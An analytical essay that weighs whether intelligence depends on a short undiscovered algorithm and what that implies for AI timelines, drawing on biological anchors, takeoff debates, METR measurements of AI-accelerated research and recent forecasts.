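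On 16 September 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 166 on Epoch's index of many tests, the highest score yet. Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but was behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

Models can also complete longer tasks than before. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that this length has doubled every four to seven months on a set of software and research tasks.

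These results refute the claim that difficult reasoning needs an undiscovered algorithm. A new method might still be necessary for learning from as little experience as a person does, or for running a long project in a changing situation without help. The results don't rule this out, because the test scores don't measure how much training an ability took, and METR uses tasks whose completion time for a person is already known.

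*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) gives a reason to take the remaining versions seriously. Whole companies build practice environments to teach models skills such as navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel. If developers were close to a system that learned as people do, Patel argues, it could learn these skills on the job and the environments would be a waste of effort. His argument shows that developers didn't have such a learner in December 2025, but not that they need one. A model that has practised enough kinds of work might be able to do most jobs anyway.

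Byrnes replies that impressive AI results aren't what he means by general intelligence. His test in *Foom & Doom 1* was whether an AI could found a billion-dollar company unaided. He compares the AI of 2025 to people who could do narrow parts of running a business but needed outsiders to keep stepping in, assign them tasks and hold the larger project together. His 2026 analysis adds that language models get their abilities almost entirely by imitating their training data.

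None of the 2026 results above comes from an attempt at Byrnes's test. Critics object that almost no human could pass it. That is a good objection if the question is whether AI matches an ordinary adult, but Byrnes is asking what one brain design can learn to do, and a few people with that design have built such companies.

The test is still a poor way to settle whether a new core is necessary. It would take years to run, and although a language model that passed would refute Byrnes's prediction, a failure wouldn't show that a new algorithm is needed. The model might have lacked practice at running companies, or customers or banks might have refused to deal with it.

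## What each sense of simplicity implies for AI timelines

In 2010, Salamon and colleagues worked out six things forecasters should expect if intelligence is "intelligible", meaning that efficient algorithms for it follow from simple general principles. We can now compare most of these expectations with what happened.

| Expected if intelligence is intelligible | The record up to December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
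| Human-level AI comes from a conceptual breakthrough, not from more hardware or an accumulation of special tricks | A few ideas mattered a great deal, but only with enormous amounts of hardware |
| It comes without much warning | Models improved in public for years, with some sharp surprises |
| If AI comes through neuroscience, researchers learn why the brain works before they can copy a whole brain into a computer | Untested, because AI mostly advanced by other routes |
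| Superhuman AI is far better than people at designing AI | AI speeds up AI research, but people still direct most of it |
| Growth past the human level is sudden | Progress has sped up, but over years |
| People can understand powerful AI well enough to make it demonstrably safe | Developers can't explain most of what their models do |

Salamon and colleagues also described the opposite case. If intelligence isn't intelligible, AI should develop gradually, as a black-box technology too complicated for proofs or advance control. That describes language models fairly well, but the core of their training method fits in Karpathy's 200 lines. The 2010 paper treated the simplicity of the learning algorithm and of the trained mind as one property, but a short algorithm turned out to produce a huge, opaque mind.

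The paper also treated a breakthrough and more hardware as alternatives, but most of the transformer's benefit appeared only when developers added hardware. Salamon and colleagues called their evidence "extremely preliminary" and thought it only weakly favoured an abrupt takeoff.

### What follows from each sense

If a short learning algorithm is still missing, we can't predict when it will be found from the progress of today's systems. Somebody might find it next year or in thirty years, and most of the work before then would look like failure. How suddenly it changes things depends on how much computation it needs. Byrnes expects it to need a thousandth of GPT-4's training computation. A cluster that could train GPT-4 in three months would finish such a run in about two hours, so its owners could go far beyond a human-sized model almost at once. If the algorithm needed as much computation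 as language models do, people would probably see small, weak versions first.

Byrnes expects a superintelligence to need little compute to run. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that tens of thousands of people and groups would therefore be able to train one, so governments couldn't control superintelligence by watching a few giant data centres.

Uniform structure makes forecasting much easier, because progress then follows the supply of computation. Suppose some ability needs 1,000 times as much computation as developers use now, and they quadruple the computation in their training runs every year. They'll reach it in five years, since 4^5 is 1,024. If better methods also triple what they get from each operation every year, the wait is a little under three years. This progress slows down when money, chips or electricity run short. The figure of 1,000 is the weakest part of the forecast, because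 scaling laws predict how well a network will guess the next word, but nobody has a reliable rule for how much computation it takes to train one that can run a company.

A mind that has to hold a great deal of information can develop only as fast as it gets data and experience. Language models had a head start because people had already written so much down. Other knowledge comes more slowly. A developer can run thousands of simulated web browsers at once, but has to wait five years to learn whether a company founded today will survive that long. But once one model has learned something, its developer can copy it, so a skill that took years to acquire can spread in a day. If Karpathy is right that a billion weights are enough for the reasoning part, the main effect comes after training, because a model that small could run on a phone.

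If intelligence has many separate parts, AI should improve gradually and unevenly, as engineers supply one part after another. Employers could still see a sudden jump in how well AI does a job, because a job can require many abilities at once. Suppose a job needs ten independent abilities and fails if any one of them fails. If each ability works 80 percent of the time, AI completes the job in about 11 percent of attempts. At 99 percent each, it completes the job in about 90 percent of attempts.

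### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to forecast AI timelines from biology. In a 2020 report, she estimated how much computation it would take, with the methods of the time, to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She called her biological reference points "biological anchors."

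| Anchor | Rough calculation | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human lifetime | 10^15 operations a second in one brain, for 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) | 10^24 |
| Genome | One lifetime of computation for each of the genome's 7.5 × 10^8 bytes | about 10^33 |
| Evolution | 10^25 operations a second in all nervous systems together, for 10^16 seconds | 10^41 |

The genome row uses a simplified version of her method but gives about the same answer. In this version, each byte of the genome corresponds to an adjustable number in a learning system, and testing whether a change helped takes something like a lifetime of experience.

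The anchors differ mostly in how much computation they include for search. The lifetime anchor assumes that engineers already have an algorithm as efficient as the brain's. The genome anchor assumes that they have to search for the contents of a short recipe, and the evolution anchor assumes that they have to repeat everything natural selection did. The genome anchor's estimate is a billion times the lifetime anchor's because engineers don't know what the recipe contains, even though it is short.

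Cotra put 65 percent of her weight on three estimates between about 10^30 and 10^36 operations. These assumed a roughly brain-sized neural network and differed in how long the network must act before its performance can be judged. She gave the genome and evolution anchors 10 percent each and the lifetime anchor 5 percent, and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all the estimates were too low. After allowing for cheaper hardware, better methods and bigger budgets, she estimated a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

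Training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations, already twenty times the raw lifetime figure. Byrnes's estimate of 2 × 10^22 is fifty times lower than the lifetime figure. By contrast, ten million H100 chips at full speed would need about 3,000 years to perform 10^33 operations. If systems like today's become transformative, the lifetime anchor, which Cotra thought least likely, will have been the closest.

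In 2022 Cotra brought her median forward to about 2040, partly because she had come to think AI able to automate AI research would be enough. She now works at METR. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes her reaction to METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026. She thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

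In 2021, Yudkowsky objected to estimating AI timelines from the computation used by brains or evolution. He argued that AI will use computation differently, so those totals are of little help in predicting when it will arrive. Many forecasters have since switched from comparing AI with the brain to measuring how much AI helps with AI research.

### Birds and aeroplanes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the brain's complexity, which many people cite against short timelines, is almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build. Even if a very simple neural network ten times the size of a brain were enough for human intelligence, the brain would still look as it does. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and wouldn't fit through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times longer would give predators more chances to kill the young. Natural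 selection was also acting on millions of animals anyway, so intricate improvements were easy to come by. And much of the brain's machinery may exist to make animals want food and offspring rather than to make them intelligent.

Kokotajlo uses flight as a precedent. In the late nineteenth century, a sceptic could have listed many things about birds that nobody understood, such as how they soar without flapping or keep their balance. Kokotajlo and a research assistant collected data on engines and found that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. He suggests that engines determined the decade in which powered flight arrived, and that the Wright brothers were first because of their ingenuity. A stronger engine makes it easier to find a design that works, but it doesn't make every design work. He says Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine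 would have failed even with an engine a hundred times better.

Kokotajlo thinks an argument from the brain can be good if it names a property that AI needs and gives a reason why engineers won't soon find a way to supply it. His best candidate is learning from little data, though he wasn't convinced by it. Later progress supports his doubts. Language models still learn from far more text than a child hears, yet they have become strong at mathematics, just as aeroplanes didn't need a bird's energy efficiency to fly.

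The aeroplane comparison is a single case, and Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence. But the logical part of his argument doesn't depend on it. The brain's complexity, like the length of the genome, sets only an upper limit on what engineers need. This removes a reason to expect long AI timelines, but it isn't evidence that they will be short.

### Does short mean soon?

Byrnes draws the boldest conclusion about speed from simplicity. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he expects that reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research, or at most two years for fifteen people. He expects zero to two years in calendar time, and thinks the AI might get there within a week, during a single training run. These estimates don't depend on the AI improving itself. He contrasts his research estimate with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo and others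 in which the same progress takes millions of person-years.

Part of his reasoning is that language models became useful early by imitating people, whereas a brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. He thinks such a system would be nearly finished by the time it could do anything that language models can't. He adds that engineers who got stuck could draw on about 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would suddenly make sense once somebody understood the main idea.

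Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered in the comments that a 30-page guide could convey much of how language models work, yet reaching today's models still took many years of research. He expects the new method to arrive in a weak form first, perhaps combined with language models. He thinks someone will use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

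Greenblatt also disputes the AlphaZero analogy. He estimates that going from a skilled human's level at Go to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more computation. If developers quadruple the computation they use for training each year, that increase would take two and a half to four years. But his estimate implies a slow transition only if the first human-level system needs a lot of computation to run. If it needs only ten H100s, 300 times as much computation would take 3,000, and large companies already own many more than that.

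He expects it will be. Byrnes asks anyone who predicts a smooth takeoff to name what would slow it down. Greenblatt answers that early versions will need perhaps 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match the best experts, and that closing this gap will take time. This seems more likely, because inventors rarely find the most efficient version of anything first. Byrnes could reply that his 30 person-years start only once the system is impressive, so years of obscure work before then don't contradict his claim. That is fair, but it makes the claim hard to check until the new method exists.

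The length of an algorithm doesn't settle the dispute over AI timelines, because even a short algorithm can take years to find. People can now describe a language model in 30 pages because they spent years working out what was unnecessary.

Byrnes said in June 2025 that the new method would probably take 5 to 25 years, though he added that nobody knows. He pointed out that language models went from not existing to GPT-4 in five years. Based on where he thought researchers stood, he doubted that anyone would succeed in less than five years.

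### Estimating the wait from the last big idea

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, assumes for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI and estimates how long the next big idea will take. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue. The transformer appeared nine years before he wrote this, so he gives another idea of that size a 25 percent chance of arriving within three years and a 50 percent chance within nine.

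His figures match a simple formula. If the last such idea came T years ago, the chance of another within t years is

t / (T + t)

To see why, suppose the present is a random moment between two big ideas, and let f be the fraction of the gap that has passed. If that fraction took T years, the whole gap is T/f years, so the time left is T(1 − f)/f. This is at most t whenever f is at least T/(T + t). If f is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the chance of that is 1 − T/(T + t), which equals t/(T + t). With T = 9, the chance is 3/12 for three years and 9/18 for nine.

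The wait should be shorter if more researchers are working. If the field now puts in three times its average effort since the last idea, t years of future work equal 3t years at the old average rate, and the formula becomes 3t/(T + 3t). The time needed for a 25 percent chance falls from three years to one, and for a 50 percent chance from nine years to three. The table repeats this calculation for other ideas on Alexander's list.

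| Last idea of this size | Years ago | Years to 25% and 50% | With effort tripled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 19.7 and 59 | 6.6 and 19.7 |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 and 16 | 1.8 and 5.3 |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 and 9 | 1 and 3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 0.7 and 2 | 0.2 and 0.7 |

The answer depends heavily on which row we choose, and the formula doesn't determine that. To choose, we would have to know how different the missing idea is from what engineers already have. Someone who thinks AI went wrong at the transformer should use a different row from someone who thinks it went wrong in 1967.

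Tripling research effort doesn't speed up progress if the next idea is three times as hard to find. Alexander thinks that growing effort and harder ideas have roughly cancelled out in the past, and that the recent influx of researchers, and soon of AI systems, should make progress faster than his estimate. He also doesn't expect a long delay between invention and use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, mostly because companies had to build up computing power that they now have.

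Even with tripled effort, the formula gives a 25 percent chance that the next transformer-sized idea takes more than nine years. At the original rate, the chance is 36 percent within five years and 74 percent within twenty-five, so only 38 percent falls in the five-to-twenty-five-year range that Byrnes considers most likely. The formula uses only one date as information about AI, so Byrnes's judgement could well be better. The formula is most useful as an argument against inferring from "we need a new idea" that AGI must be far away.

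### Is AI making ideas cheaper to find?

All these estimates would shorten if AI made new methods easier to find. As of late 2026, it clearly speeds up some research. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's combined index of tests had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the speedup.

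Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but considered that number very uncertain. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, and may exaggerate the overall improvement.

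Other evidence from Anthropic supports the same conclusion. Using ratings from its own models, the company estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic also reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before. From that figure and standard economic assumptions, Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

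If AI also doubled the speed at which people find transformer-sized ideas, Alexander's 25 percent point would move from three years to eighteen months, and his 50 percent point from nine years to four and a half. But finding a new kind of algorithm is different from doing known kinds of research faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR's view that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

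*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly tested how well a model chooses experiments, which is one part of the search. In each of eight research tasks, the model described an experiment, a fixed coding agent carried it out on a single H100, and the model read the results and decided what to try next. Human experts did the same tasks with the same coding agent. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computation as the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. Since December 2025, this efficiency had doubled about every three months.

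The quality of the final results rose much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Real research also seldom comes with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas. They classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that wasn't already in the literature, and they found none in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts didn't invent anything in these tasks either. Of their submissions, 20 percent used a known recipe, 72 percent combined known parts and 8 percent modified one. A new transformer is unlikely to come out of 40 hours on one chip, so the test is only weak evidence that AI can't find a missing core, and it can't show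 whether AI or human experts are more likely to make such a discovery.

AI has done less well on problems that people have already worked on thoroughly. In July 2026, METR let agents try to improve the public record for training a small GPT-2 quickly. Human experts needed very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent gain. The agents did better than people on small budgets, but hiring a person became cheaper once the budget passed a threshold of at most about $3,000. The agents seemed to run out of the kinds of improvement they could find.

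The same unevenness appears across fields. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined public records up to August and found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics, and no clear change in the efficiency of algorithms. One of its seven series on algorithms tracked matrix multiplication, where every improvement since 2010 had been tiny and made by people, but that finding was out of date two months later.

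### How long are the new results?

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as an example of a problem that might have an elegant proof that nobody finds. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), they had worked on it for about six weeks. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it passed the checks the next day.

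The first version of the proof was about 17 million lines long, in 175,187 files. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a readable version of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000. At forty characters a line, the compact version is about 3 million characters, roughly the length of *War and Peace*, not counting what it uses from Lean's shared library of mathematics. A prose account by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had reached 265 pages and was still incomplete.

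So the known proof isn't short. In his announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge mentions far more mathematics than he had expected and predicts that others will simplify it massively. They may, since the first cut removed more than 99 percent of the lines. For now, the proof doesn't confirm that Byrnes's example was something short that people had overlooked.

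In Kolmogorov's sense, though, the shortest Lean proof was always simple. A small program could list every possible Lean file in order of length, run the checker on each, and stop at the first that proves the hypothesis. The program needs only the checker and a statement of the problem. It would never finish in practice, so nearly all the difficulty was in the search. People had been searching for 167 years, and Alpöge and Claude finished the search in six weeks. Yudkowsky noted that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035.

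OpenAI's new method for multiplying matrices isn't a clear example of a short discovery either. The time needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as a power of n, and since 2024 the lowest proven power had been about 2.3713. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method that lowers it to 2.25. This doesn't show that the method is short, because a method with a lower power can take far more lines to write down than one with a higher power.

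These results count against Byrnes's expectation that language models will remain tools like search engines. By Alpöge's account, Claude far outpaced him near the end. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The article also says that skill at proofs may not extend far beyond mathematics and code.

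Proofs differ from learning algorithms mainly in how easily they can be checked. A computer can check a proof without any new experiment, but the full value of an idea like the transformer becomes clear only in a large, expensive training run. AI should therefore help less with finding new learning algorithms than with proofs. This difference matters less if Byrnes is right that the core of intelligence needs little computation. An algorithm that reaches human level on a gaming card would take little computation to test, so AI systems could try thousands of candidates. That makes it more likely that AI, rather than people, will find the algorithm, provided that partly correct versions already produce results a search can detect.

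### Current forecasts and what they assume

Forecasters rarely state an assumption about simplicity, so most of the last column below is an inference from their methods.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Assumption about simplicity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benjamin Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year | The known learning algorithm is enough, and the rest of research yields to more of the same training |
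| AI Futures Model (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | Median for superintelligence in mid-2030 | No missing core; progress depends on computation and research skill |
| Thomas Kwa | AI does 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032 | Much the same, in a model with fewer parts |
| Scott Alexander | If a new idea is necessary, 25 percent by 2029 and 50 percent by 2035 | The idea may be long or short, but ideas keep arriving at least as fast as before |
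| Andrej Karpathy | AGI about a decade after October 2025 | A small core, with several abilities still missing |
| Steven Byrnes | A new kind of AI between 2030 and 2050, probably | A short algorithm, still unfound and cheap to run |

Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads. This extrapolation assumes that the last tasks to automate are no harder than the first. If research has many parts and the final ones include choosing what to work on, the trend could slow well before it reaches 100 percent. Kwa's estimate, listed in METR's *Notes*, dates from February 2026, before most of the evidence on acceleration. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance deep learning.

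When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into the AI Futures Model as an experiment, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The chance that better research judgement alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that judgement in frontier laboratories improves as fast as it does on their small tasks. It also assumes that choosing good experiments will continue to be enough for progress, which they warn may slow if it comes to depend on new ideas.

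The forecasts refer to different events, so we can't simply average their dates. AI could do nearly all of Anthropic's research in 2028 and still be unable to found and run a company on its own, in which case Todd and Byrnes would both be right. Forecasts with similar dates can also differ greatly on what happens before superintelligence. Byrnes's earliest date is close to the AI Futures Model's median, but he expects the year before superintelligence to look fairly ordinary, while the decisive method is still obscure. In the model, AI has taken over coding by then, and outsiders with access to the laboratories' data could see superintelligence coming.
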